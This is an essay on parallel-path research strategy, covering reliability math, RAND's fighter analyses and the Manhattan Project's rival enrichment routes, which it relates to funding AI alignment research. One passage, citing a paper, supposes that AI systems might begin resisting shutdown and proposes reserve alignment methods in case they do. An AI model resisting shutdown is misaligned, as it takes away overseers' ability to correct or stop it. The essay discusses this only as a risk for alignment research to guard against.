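# Parallel paths to one critical component: engineering precedents and the case for alignment funding

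## Programs that need every part, and what a second path adds

A conjunctive program succeeds only if every component works. The Manhattan Project was one, because an atomic bomb needed both fissionable material and a working design. Often nobody knows at the start how to make one of the components. Managers can then use a series strategy, backing the approach that looks best and turning to another only if it fails. Or they can use a parallel-path strategy, funding two or more different approaches, called paths, at once and keeping whichever works.

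Industry has long worked this way. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that in 1934 DuPont synthesized 81 polyamides in its search for the material that became nylon, and carried five into further experiments. Economists began analysing parallel paths in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied weapons development for the US Air Force. According to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, they objected to planners who tried to specify an entire weapon system before development began. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel paths were most clearly justified when the advance sought was large, the best approach was uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

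Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of its agendas depend on every claim in a chain holding. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an AI system by having it argue against another before a human judge. The paper's argument that the trained system would be safe requires four claims to be true, including that the system has become good at debating and that the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors.

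### The product rule

The chance that a conjunctive program succeeds is the product of its components' chances, each taken given that the components already counted work. For three components A, B and C:

P(program) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

When the components are independent, the conditional probabilities reduce to individual ones, and the chance that every component works is their product. The result is usually lower than people expect. In an example from an open eCampusOntario textbook, a machine with four parts of reliability 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 has an overall reliability of 0.17, less than half that of its worst part.

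When two components share a foundation, the success of one makes the other more likely to succeed. Suppose each has a 0.6 chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of getting both is 0.36. If they depend on the same piece of physics, so that either both work or both fail, it is 0.6. This dependence helps a program that needs every component, but dependence between two paths to the same component hurts the program, because the second path is meant to work when the first fails.

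A hypothetical program needs four independent components, each with one path that has a 0.6 chance of success. The program's chance of success is 0.6⁴, or 0.13. If one component gets an independent second path, also at 0.6, it fails only if both paths fail, which has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance. The component's chance of success rises to 0.84 and the program's to 0.18. If all four components get a second path, the program's chance rises to 0.84⁴, or 0.50, so doubling the number of projects from four to eight makes success nearly four times as likely.

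### Backing up parts or backing up the program

A funder could instead split the same eight projects into two separate programs, each with all four components. Each program has a 0.13 chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87², or 0.24. That is about half the chance of success from backing up each component.

The difference comes from cases in which the two programs together solve every component but neither solves all of them. For example, one program might solve components one, two and three while the other solves only the fourth. If parts can move between programs, there are sixteen ways to choose one path for each component, instead of two, and only one of those combinations has to work.

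Under the Barlow–Proschan principle, redundancy at the level of the component makes a system more reliable than redundancy at the level of the whole system. The classic version assumed that parts fail independently. *Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems* (You and Li, 2025) proves the result without that assumption. For any pattern of working and failed parts, a system that can combine parts across two copies does at least as well as one that cannot, so it also does at least as well on average, even when failures are correlated. For a system of two components, the paper shows that the gap in reliability is exactly the probability that one copy has only its first part working while the other has only its second. If each part independently has a 0.6 chance of working, the gap is 0.12, and reliability rises from 0.59 to 0.71.

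Their theorem assumes that the pattern of dependence stays the same under both arrangements. A machine designer can usually accept this assumption, but a research funder should hesitate, because researchers in two isolated programs may well think more differently from each other than two teams who report to the same component manager and read each other's drafts. Component-level funding could lose some of its advantage as a result.

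La Manna (2013), in *Multi-task Research and Research Joint Ventures*, argues that whenever a research project has more than one obstacle, firms in a joint venture have an intrinsic advantage over firms working alone, because they can organise the research more efficiently. Partners can assign teams to obstacles instead of each having to overcome all of them, as independent rivals must.

A more serious limit is the interface, meaning what one component must accept from or supply to another for the two to work together. The figure of 0.50 assumes that any working version of one part fits any working version of the next. Suppose instead that parts from the same team always fit, while a mixed set fits with probability c. The eight projects then have a 0.24 + 0.26c chance of success. This is 0.50 at c = 1, 0.37 at c = 0.5, and 0.24 at c = 0, the same as for two separate programs. If no team has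 designed its parts to fit together, the chance could be lower than 0.24. The benefit of a second path to a component therefore depends partly on settling early what that component must connect to.

### Which part gains most

Few funders can double everything. If a component has chance p, then two independent paths to it, each at p, succeed with chance

1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p)

The other components have not changed, so the second path multiplies the whole program's chance by (2 − p). For a component at 0.2 the factor is 1.8. For one at 0.9 it is 1.1. In the textbook's machine, a like spare for the part at 0.4 lifts the whole from 0.17 to 0.28, while a like spare for the part at 0.9 lifts it only to 0.19. (If the components are not independent of one another, p here means the chance that this one works given that the rest do.)

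Boland (1993), in *Stochastic Inequalities for a Redundancy Enhancement to a Series or Parallel System*, proves the corresponding result for the lifetimes of machines that need all their parts. A spare of the same kind as the original, running alongside it, helps most when it backs up the weakest part. The result also holds for a spare of fixed quality that could back up any part, and the advantage of choosing the weakest part is then larger. A spare with a 0.5 chance of success triples the program's chance when it backs up a component at 0.2, but raises it by less than six percent when it backs up one at 0.9. For research, the (2 − p) version, in which the spare has the same chance as the original, is probably the safer guide. A component is usually at 0.2 because the problem is hard, so the next approach is likely to have a low chance too.

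The rule is practical because it needs only a ranking of the components, whereas precise probabilities take a lot of work to estimate. *Parallel Funding of R&D Tasks with Probabilistic Outcomes* describes a method for funding redundant tasks across the parts of a project. In its examples, which come from the development of a solar module, collecting the data took much longer than the computing. Identifying the bottleneck component, the one least likely to be ready in time, takes less work, though people can get that wrong too.

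A second path of equal quality at most doubles the program's chance of success. A program that needs every part is also no more likely to succeed than its weakest part, so if one part has a 0.01 chance of working, the program's chance stays below 0.01 no matter how many backups the other parts have.

### When the component may be out of reach

The analysis so far has assumed that two paths to a component succeed or fail independently, which is the assumption most likely to be false. For example, it may be impossible to make the component with present knowledge or in the time available, in which case every path would fail. A single fact or event that makes several paths fail together is called a common cause.

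The simplest model of it has two numbers. Let s be the chance that the component is achievable. If it is, each path works with chance q, independently of the rest; if it is not, none does. Given an achievable component, all n paths fail with chance (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one delivers is

s[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Suppose s = 0.75 and q = 0.8. One path has a 0.60 chance of success, as in the earlier example. Two paths raise the chance to 0.72 and three to 0.74, but no number of paths can raise it above 0.75. If the paths were independent, each with a 0.60 chance, two would give 0.84 and three 0.94. A funder cannot tell which situation holds from the success rate of single attempts, because that rate is 0.60 in both.

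The two models differ in what one path's failure implies for the others. If the paths are independent, the second still has a 0.60 chance of success after the first fails. In the common-cause model, the first failure raises the chance that the component is out of reach from 0.25 to about 0.63 and lowers the second path's chance of success to 0.30. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) builds a fuller model on the same idea. A solver thinks up approaches, each valid or flawed independently of the others, but the problem's unknown difficulty determines how quickly effort on any valid approach leads to a solution. A failure could mean either a bad idea or a hard problem, so it lowers the solver's estimate of every approach's chances. If hard problems can never be solved and each approach gets a fixed amount of effort, the model reduces to the formula above, with s as the chance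 that the problem is easy. If hard problems can be solved slowly, there is no absolute ceiling on the chance of success, but two or more paths are still less likely to produce a success than the same number of independent paths with the same individual chances.

The table shows the four-component program recalculated under each assumption. In the right-hand column, each component has its own common cause, unrelated to the other components' causes, with s = 0.75 and q = 0.8.

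| Arrangement | Projects | Independent paths | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path to each component | 4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Second path to one component | 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Two complete, separate programs | 8 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Second path to every component | 8 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Backing up individual components still works better than copying the whole program, as it must by You and Li's theorem, but most of its advantage is gone. Even unlimited paths to all four components would raise the program's chance of success to only 0.75⁴, or 0.32.

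The common cause also means that backing up the weakest part is not always best, because a second path now multiplies the program's chance by (2 − q), regardless of s. Compare a component at 0.2 because it is probably unachievable (s = 0.25, q = 0.8) with one at 0.5 that is certainly achievable but hard to get right (s = 1, q = 0.5). A second path raises the program's chance by a factor of 1.2 for the first component and 1.5 for the second. A funder therefore has to ask why a component is weak, since doubt about which approach will work is a better reason to fund a second path than doubt about whether any approach will work.

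### Paths, spares and copies

The formulas for research paths come from the theory of spare parts, but not all of that theory carries over. In Boland's terms, an active spare runs alongside the original, and a standby spare starts when the original stops. In both cases the engineers already have a design that works, but they do not know how long a particular pump or valve will last. Researchers do not yet know whether they have a working design. Parallel paths raise the chance of having a component to install, but they do not make the installed component more reliable. Once researchers find a working design they can drop the other paths, and the finished machine may contain no redundancy.

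AI safety uses both kinds of redundancy, under similar names. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses defense in depth, in which several protections guard one system at the same time. Ten protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. These layers resemble active spares and must be able to operate together, but Dung and Mai point out that some pairs of alignment methods cannot. Rival research paths don't have to be compatible with each other, because the program will use only one of them. Each only has to fit the other components. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve, so that developers could switch if, say, AI systems began to resist being shut down. A reserve method is closer to a parallel path that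 a program maintains after choosing another.

Parallel paths also differ from plain duplication, where two teams build the same design. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) makes distinct approaches part of the definition, and Nelson had already answered the complaint about wasteful duplication by observing that the designs differ. A second team on the same design protects only against poor execution. The design's soundness is a common cause for both teams, so the formula applies with s as the chance that the design is sound. If that chance is 0.75 and each team has a 0.8 chance of executing well, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 0.72. With two unrelated designs, each built by one team and individually just as risky, it is 0.84.

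Two paths can be more or less different from each other. The vaccine alliance Gavi described a COVID-19 portfolio that mixed mRNA, DNA, recombinant protein and viral vector vaccines so that the candidates would not all share the same risks of failure. A portfolio of ten mRNA candidates would have been as large but a much poorer hedge. Scherer warns that the independence assumed in such calculations can fail when a single organization launches all the trials and favours certain broad technical approaches. That warning applies to any funder with settled views about what will work.

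## How many paths to pay for, and when to drop them

A manager who wants rival paths to a component has to decide how many to start and when to drop the weaker ones. The RAND economists took up both questions after studying how unreliable early estimates had been for the Air Force.

### The trouble with choosing on paper

*Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) reviews the development histories of many postwar fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing-navigation systems. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) draws on about fifty case studies. Of six then-recent fighters, four came out of development with a different engine from the one planned, three had different electronics, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. In a wider group of 24 weapon systems, only three kept the engine first chosen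 for them. The principles of radar were well understood by 1945, yet in ten of twelve radar programs, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

If estimates are this poor, a planner who compares designs on paper may well pick the wrong one. Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, argued that a developer should start on a course that could lead to many end products and narrow the choice as work proceeds. Lenfle recounts their example of two imaginary managers. Mr. Optimizer looks for the best design at the outset, while Mr. Skeptic commits money in stages and reviews what he knows before each one. Arrow (1955), in *Economic Aspects of Military Research and Development*, had already argued that avoiding duplication was not necessarily a virtue. Nelson then modeled Mr. Skeptic's method, using the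 atomic bomb as his historical example.

Scherer, then at Harvard, thought the RAND group had exaggerated the uncertainty. In a comment printed with Klein's paper, he guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical difficulties caused less than 30 percent of the departures from planned time and cost in the programs his own group had studied. He blamed the rest on people, who made optimistic estimates to sell a program, changed their minds about what they wanted, or failed to provide the money. One fighter went through four engines, and lost the first because a higher-priority aircraft needed it. Klein replied that the right decision is usually clear only in retrospect. He added that the errors in early estimates varied widely, so decision makers could not correct them all by the same factor.

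The variation in the estimates' errors matters more here than their optimism. If every estimate were too low by the same proportion, the designs would still be in the right order and a planner could pick the best. A second path can also protect against some of the failures Scherer blamed on people. If an engine goes to another aircraft, the project needs a replacement just as it would if the engine did not work. But a second path does not help if a budget cut stops both.

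### Nelson's fighter

Scherer describes an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly, after which the Air Force knows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. Engineers can eventually make any of the designs work, so a second prototype only protects against extra expense and delay.

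If the Air Force builds n prototypes at once, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars, and the expected time in months, are then

cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

time = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million but lowers the chance of having to finish a poor design from 0.6 to 0.36, which saves an average of 0.24 × $50 million, or $12 million. The second prototype therefore reduces the expected cost to $88 million and the expected time until the fighter is ready to 50.8 months.

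A third prototype lowers the chance of a poor design by another 0.144. That saves only $7.2 million in development, so the total rises to $90.8 million, but the fighter arrives 4.3 months sooner. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay, which Nelson assumed to be $1 million a month. A poor design then costs $80 million more than a good one, with $50 million from development and $30 million from delay. The third prototype is worth 0.144 × $80 million, or $11.5 million, which is more than it costs. A fourth lowers the chance of a poor design by only 0.086 and is worth $6.9 million, which is less than it costs. Three is therefore the best number to build at once, as it would be for any cost of delay between about $0.65 million and $2.2 million a month.

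The table gives the results for one to five prototypes and for two other schedules explained below. The last column adds $1 million for each month.

| Schedule | Cost ($ million) | Months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
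| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two, then three more if both are poor | 84.7 | 49.5 | 134.2 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the second prototype. The totals for two, three and four prototypes are within about $3 million of each other, so a manager who is unsure of the exact odds can choose any of the three without losing much.

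### Trying one path at a time

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared only different numbers of simultaneous prototypes. The Air Force could instead build one and, if it proved poor, set it aside and build another. If it tries up to three designs this way, finishing a poor one only when all three are poor, it builds 1.96 prototypes on average, for $19.6 million. The chance of ending up with a poor design is 0.216, the same as when it builds three at once. The expected total cost is $80.4 million, lower than for any number of simultaneous prototypes, but the fighter takes 65.7 months.

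This series strategy costs $10.4 million less than building three at once but takes 19.2 months longer. It is the better choice if a month of delay costs less than about $540,000. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, it is worse by nearly $9 million.

Scherer also wanted the series strategy in the comparison for a wider reason. He and the economist Merton Peck had described development as a tradeoff between time and cost, in which a manager who is already working efficiently can finish sooner only by spending more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, denied this, insisting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. The series strategy is cheaper than building either one prototype or two, so the Air Force does have to pay for speed. Without it, Nelson's first two rows seem to support Schriever, because two prototypes are both quicker and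 cheaper than one.

Scherer also thought that a fixed charge for each month of delay missed what a late project loses, which is the benefit it would have produced in the meantime. He proposed choosing the completion date T to maximise

∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H

Here v(t) is the rate at which the finished project produces benefits at time t, r is the discount rate, H is the end of the period the manager cares about, and C(T) is the cost of finishing by T. A manager should pay for more speed until saving another month would cost more than that month's discounted benefits. Larger benefits justify running more paths at once.

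Managers can also mix the two strategies. Suppose the Air Force builds two prototypes, and builds three more only if both are poor. In Nelson's example, this has an expected cost of $84.7 million and takes 49.5 months on average, which is cheaper and quicker than building two at once and finishing whatever they yield. If the first two fail, testing three new designs and finishing the best takes an average of 46.5 months and costs $90.8 million, while finishing one of the poor designs would take 50 months and cost $100 million. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the mixed schedule is about $3 million cheaper than building three at once. This assumes that the first two failures do not make the other designs less likely to succeed, as they would if the designs shared a cause of failure.

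### Long odds and larger numbers

RAND researchers concluded that paths beyond the third or fourth added little, according to Lenfle, who cites a 1960 book by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean. That is about right for odds like Nelson's. If each path independently has a chance p of success, adding one to n existing paths raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.4, the first path adds 0.40, the fourth 0.09 and the fifth 0.05.

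At lower odds the gains start smaller but shrink much more slowly. When p is 0.01, the hundredth path still adds more than a third as much as the first. *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market* (Comanor and Scherer, 2011) reports that Scherer's simulations in the 1960s justified 10 to 20 parallel paths when each had a 0.2 chance of success, and as many as 200 when each had a 0.01 chance. The case for 200 depended on success being very valuable and on having enough promising alternatives to try. Chemists screening molecules may have 200 candidates, but a funder looking for distinct approaches to a theoretical problem probably has far fewer, and some of those are likely to fail for the same reason.

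When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, it also helps to spread the attempts over time. Scherer worked out the cheapest way to reach a 0.95 chance of at least one success within six periods, when each project has a 0.05 chance. His schedule runs 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. That makes 60 projects if none succeeds before the last period, but the expected number is about 23. Running them all at once would take 59. Running them one at a time would take about 19 on average, but the search could last 59 periods. The groups start small because an early success makes the later groups unnecessary. Costs rose little when the schedule departed modestly from this pattern.

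Scherer's later simulations asked how much of this staging a project needs. Each trial had a 0.01 chance of success, cost $1,000 and took a year. One success would bring in $25,000 a year until the twenty-fifth year, discounted at 6 percent. For each number of rounds, Scherer found the number of trials that gave the highest expected profit:

| Rounds | Trials if none succeeds early | Chance of success | Expected years |
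|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 0.89 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 0.93 | 1.92 |

A second round raised profits substantially, while a third and fourth added little. More rounds let the manager plan more trials, because an early success may make the later ones unnecessary. The overall chance of success therefore rises down the table, even though every trial has the same odds.

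These simulations assumed that researchers learned nothing from failed trials. Scherer had found earlier that the case for working in series is stronger if completed projects improve the prospects of later ones, and the case for parallel work is stronger if projects running at the same time help each other. When paths differ in their odds of success, the manager should start with the most promising.

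The ranking may be wrong. In 1714 Isaac Newton gave the British Parliament a list of possible ways to find longitude at sea, and Comanor and Scherer note that the one he thought least promising eventually won the prize. In another case they describe, the winning approach was not on the funder's list. The US military services issued a dozen parallel contracts for packing transistors into smaller spaces, and none succeeded. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which saw the demand, then invented the integrated circuit. Fairchild's predecessor had repeatedly tried and failed to win one of the contracts. Twelve paths would have been plenty by RAND's rule of thumb, but the rule applies only if the funder has included at least one approach that can work.

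Funding many paths also makes sense when several successes would each be worth having. Scherer modelled this as throwing darts at a board of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few very large. At $6,000 a throw, someone with perfect aim would stop after 22 throws, having hit every payoff worth more than the cost. Someone throwing at random did best on average with 50 throws. A drug company can sell several successful drugs, so it has good reason to keep funding new attempts. A program that needs only one working version of a component has less reason to, unless the versions differ greatly in quality.

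### What early tests have to show

Parallel paths are affordable when a manager can learn which ones to drop before paying for most of the work. Klein compared two extreme cases. In the first, a program costs $100 million and the developer learns nothing until it has spent all of it, so the developer may as well act on the early estimates. In the second, $15 or $20 million buys a much better estimate, so the developer can start several designs and eliminate the weak ones.

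The evidence he collected was closer to the second case. In jet engines, serious problems could appear after a developer had spent more than $150 million, but a test of a preliminary model costing perhaps $5 to $15 million gave much better predictions than a design study. After a third to a half of the spending, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good. Klein also compared 35 estimates of when eight missiles would be ready with the actual dates. The errors fell fairly steadily as development went on, although in one program the estimates did not improve significantly until late. Because spending is lighter in the early stages, steady learning over time means that each dollar spent early yields more information than one spent later.

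In Nelson's example, the second prototype lowers the chance of a poor design by 0.24, so it is worth up to $12 million if delay costs nothing and up to $19.2 million if each month costs $1 million. A second prototype costing $30 million would not be worth building in either case, which is why Nelson made cheap prototypes a condition. He allowed that it could be worthwhile to develop several systems completely and then give the production contract to the best. This makes sense when production costs far more than development.

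The test must also be accurate. Nelson assumes that a prototype always shows whether a design is good. Suppose instead that the test flights are right only 80 percent of the time, for good and poor designs alike, and that the Air Force discovers a mistake only after committing to a design. Building two prototypes then leads to a good design with probability 0.54 instead of 0.64. The second prototype saves $7.2 million in development costs, less than its $10 million price. If delay costs nothing, the tests would have to be right about 92 percent of the time for the second prototype to pay for itself. If each month of delay costs $1 million, 76 percent is enough. If the tests are no better than a coin toss, the second prototype is a waste regardless of its price or the project's urgency.

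In his comment on Klein, Scherer warned that developers learn different things at different times. In the programs his group had studied, doubts about technical feasibility and performance shrank early, but those about reliability, operating cost and military usefulness usually remained until late. Klein's radar cases fit this warning rather well, since most of the spending came after the first full-scale test and reliability was the largest problem. An early test can therefore be a good basis for dropping designs that will not work at all, but a poor one for choosing between two that work but may keep breaking down.

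### Keeping a backup alive

In Nelson's example, the Air Force drops every design but one after the prototype stage, because by then it knows for certain which designs are good. Real tests leave some doubt, so a manager has to decide whether to keep paying for a second path.

If dropping a path is permanent, keeping it for another stage is worth the chance that the leading path fails, times the chance that the backup then works, times the value of having the component. Often a team can set its work aside and return to it later, so dropping the path risks only a delay. If the leading path has a 0.2 chance of failing, restarting the backup would lose 20 months, and each month of delay costs $1 million, then keeping the backup alive is worth at most $4 million. As the leading path passes more tests, its chance of failure falls, while each further stage of work on the backup tends to cost more,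 so eventually the backup is no longer worth funding.

Christoph Loch and his colleagues, whose work Lenfle reviews, likewise advise managers to select a path as early as possible, because costs are lowest at the beginning, and to use what the rejected teams have learned. Lenfle objects that most of this literature treats the paths as fixed alternatives, when managers can also combine them, add new ones or move people between them.

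In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom combined studies of actual projects with a computer simulation of the manager's choice. They concluded that managers could collect the economic data such calculations require in real projects, and that ignoring it was likely to be costly. They also saw several uses for a parallel strategy besides protection against failure. For example, it can give better information for the final choice, and Lenfle quotes them as saying it can stimulate competition and build wider technical competence.

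But competition does not always help. Scherer thought a rival might push a contractor to assign its best engineers, but a contractor who expected to lose might move them to more promising work. He also thought talent could be a tighter limit than money. If only a few people can solve a problem, splitting them between two approaches may lower the chances of both, and the formulas above, which hold p fixed as n grows, would overstate the gain. Choosing between paths also takes effort, and Scherer had seen project managers fall behind because they had more technical alternatives than they could evaluate.

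The two men also disagreed about how tightly to specify the parts of a system. Klein observed that almost all the outstanding programs had begun with a loose definition of the product and had tested rough hardware early. Scherer answered that engineers need firm limits, so that nobody delivers a 12-cubic-foot navigation system for an aircraft with 9 cubic feet of space. But he accepted that a radically new engine design should stay free of such limits until tests show it is sound. Until then, the people building neighbouring components must either leave room for every surviving path or risk having to redesign their work when the manager chooses one.

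## The Manhattan Project: rival routes to the material and the bomb

The Manhattan Project needed an explosive material and a weapon to set it off, and it pursued parallel paths to both. The material's atoms had to split when struck by neutrons and release enough new neutrons to split others. In 1942 physicists had two candidates, uranium-235 (U-235) and plutonium. U-235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium, and it is hard to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest and only about one percent lighter. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, which the project called a pile. Nobody had yet made a usable amount of either material or built a working pile.

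### Five routes to the material

Vannevar Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency then in charge of the bomb project, and James Conant was his chief adviser on it. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account released in 1945, reports that Conant sent Bush a memorandum on 14 May 1942 naming five production methods that seemed about equally likely to succeed. Three would separate U-235, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, by pumping it through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), or by bending beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets (the electromagnetic method). The other two would make plutonium, either in a pile that slowed its neutrons with graphite or in one that used heavy water. Lenfle's later account dates the memorandum to 14 May in one place and 14 April in another, and describes all five methods as ways of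 separating uranium.

Taking all five methods to production would commit the government to spending $500 million. Conant did not want to drop any of them yet. He thought that even if every method worked, some might take six months or a year longer than others, and nobody could tell which. Anyone who discarded two or three might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

A rough calculation shows what the extra routes were worth. Suppose every route works eventually, but each is late by anything from zero to twelve months, with all delays equally likely and independent of one another. With n routes, the quickest is then late by an average of

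12/(n + 1) months

On average, a single route finishes six months late, the fastest of two finishes four months late, and the fastest of five finishes two months late. If each route costs $100 million, adding the second saves two months, at $50 million a month, and adding the fifth saves only 0.4 months, at $250 million a month.

Whether a month was worth $250 million depended on what the bomb would do. The United States was spending more than $100 million a day on the war, so a weapon that ended it a month sooner would easily repay the cost of the fifth route, but one that merely added to the existing bombing might not. According to Smyth, Conant thought the crucial question was how effective the bombs would be, which nobody knew. If they were decisive, they would justify virtually unlimited effort. Conant also thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead, and that a delay of three months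 could be fatal.

According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, after meeting the scientific leaders on 23 May, Conant could either recommend what he called a "Napoleonic" program on every front or stake everything on one method and perhaps end up with no bomb. He chose the Napoleonic program, more out of despair at the lack of agreement than enthusiasm. He also admitted to Bush that if he did not approve everyone's project, some disappointed scientists might take their case to the country's leading physicists or to the public.

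Harold Urey, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who were between them responsible for the scientific work on all five methods, also had a say in the recommendation, because they took part in the May meeting. A group like that is likely to vote to continue everything, whether or not it is a good idea. Conant later stressed in Groueff (1965), *Interview with Dr. James Conant*, that the group had recommended an all-out effort only "if" the urgency justified it. Only the president could judge that, because only he could weigh the bomb against everything else the war required.

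Bush sent the plan to President Roosevelt in June, and Roosevelt approved it after asking whether Bush had the money. By then the leaders counted four methods instead of five. Hershberg lists the four as the three uranium methods and plutonium, counting the two piles as one.

### Which routes survived

The ranking of the methods changed several times. An early official report in the National Security Archive described the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion as the two methods approaching a practical test. During the first half of 1942, Lawrence made good progress with the electromagnetic method at Berkeley, but no method was clearly ahead, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project. In late October Conant told Bush that the centrifuge was now the "weakest horse". On 12 November the project's leaders approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic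 method, and reduced the centrifuge work to limited research. The centrifuge's supporters kept trying to revive it until January 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, refused to extend the work.

Scherer notes that low-income nations that wanted to enrich uranium later came to prefer the centrifuge. Conant's judgment was therefore wrong as a guide to the best long-run design, but he was probably right about which design could be ready during the war. A program with a deadline can sensibly drop an approach that would have worked eventually.

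Conant doubted the plutonium route too. He was "boggled" by the difficulty of planning around an element that nobody had produced in visible quantities, and he suspected its supporters of caring as much about nuclear power as about a bomb. When Compton told him that this was the time for faith, Conant replied that the project needed works. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a graphite pile, which proved that a pile could run.

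In November a committee of industrial engineers had reviewed the remaining routes. The Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw Groves, summarised their findings in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), now in the National Security Archive. The engineers gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance of success and thought the pile might produce results soonest. They did not consider the electromagnetic method practical, because it would need at least 22,000 units, called cells, at their current capacity to produce a kilogram of U-235 a day. They recommended a plant of only 110 cells, mainly so that physicists would have 100 grams of U-235 to measure.

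The table compares the committee's estimates from December 1942 with what the government had spent on each route by the end of 1945, according to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The later figures include the cost of running the plants.

| Route | Estimate, December 1942 ($ million) | Spent by end of 1945 ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 150 | 512 | Began production in January 1945 |
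| Electromagnetic | 10, for a small plant | 478 | Did the final stage of enrichment |
| Graphite pile | 100 | 390 | Made plutonium for two of the first three bombs |
| Heavy water | 20, for water plants | 27 | Supplied heavy water, but no production pile |
| Centrifuge | Research only | – | Ended in 1944 |
| Thermal diffusion | Not in the plan | 16 | Did the first stage of enrichment |

The engineers had ranked the electromagnetic method last, but it received almost as much money as their first choice and supplied the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. Scherer's count of four routes carried into production is correct only if it includes thermal diffusion, which was not among Conant's five.

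The committee had hoped in June to narrow the methods to one or two by the end of the year, but in December it had three and thought it unsafe to drop another. Bush gave Roosevelt the same advice in a letter, also in the National Security Archive, even though the project was about to begin full-scale construction. The estimated total cost was now $400 million. Roosevelt approved $500 million on 28 December, and the final cost was around $2 billion.

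The cost rose partly because nobody knew how much material a bomb needed. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was, expecting an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it might be wrong by a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. In June the planners had assumed a bomb would need 5 to 10 kilograms, but by December they thought an efficient explosion would take 25. They now needed much larger plants to produce several bombs, whichever method they used.

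Nelson had used the atomic bomb to illustrate a strategy of testing several designs cheaply and completing the best, but after 1942 the project followed a much more expensive strategy. To save time, Groves built production plants without waiting for pilot plants or finished research. The managers therefore learned which routes were slow from the production plants themselves, after paying for most of the work. This could make sense only if delay was extremely harmful.

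The two materials were good hedges for each other because they were uncertain for different reasons. Scientists understood U-235 fairly well but found it very hard to separate. Plutonium was easier to separate because it differs chemically from the uranium around it, but almost nobody knew how it behaved. The physicists put the chance that U-235 would explode at 95 percent or better and were less sure of plutonium. Building more plants would not have helped, though, if neither material could explode.

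### The gun and its backup

In 1943 Robert Oppenheimer's new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, began designing the bomb. The favoured design was a gun that fires one piece of fissionable material into another to form a mass large enough to explode. The rival design, implosion, surrounds a core with conventional explosives that crush it. Engineers had long experience with guns, but nobody had built a working implosion device.

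Oppenheimer made the gun the first priority and assigned a small group to develop implosion as a backup. A still smaller group studied the "Super", a fusion bomb that he did not expect to be ready during the war but thought too powerful to ignore. Most of the gun work concentrated on plutonium because it was the less familiar material, and a working plutonium gun would need only minor changes to use uranium.

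This plan assumed that plutonium from the production piles would behave like the tiny samples already available. Plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. In a gun, a stray neutron can start the chain reaction too soon, while the two pieces are still coming together. The material then blows itself apart before much of it has reacted, which is called a "fizzle."

The early samples had come from a cyclotron, which makes tiny quantities of plutonium by firing particles at a target. In April 1944 Los Alamos received the first plutonium from a pile. Its rate of spontaneous fission was five times higher, because the intense neutron bombardment in a pile also produces a second kind of plutonium that splits spontaneously more often. Scientists repeated the measurements until July and got the same result. The gun was too slow for the plutonium the project was preparing to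 produce.

The laboratory could hardly have discovered this on paper or from cyclotron plutonium alone, because the important difference came from the production method. An early test of whether two components fit can therefore mislead if one is a laboratory sample that differs from the factory product.

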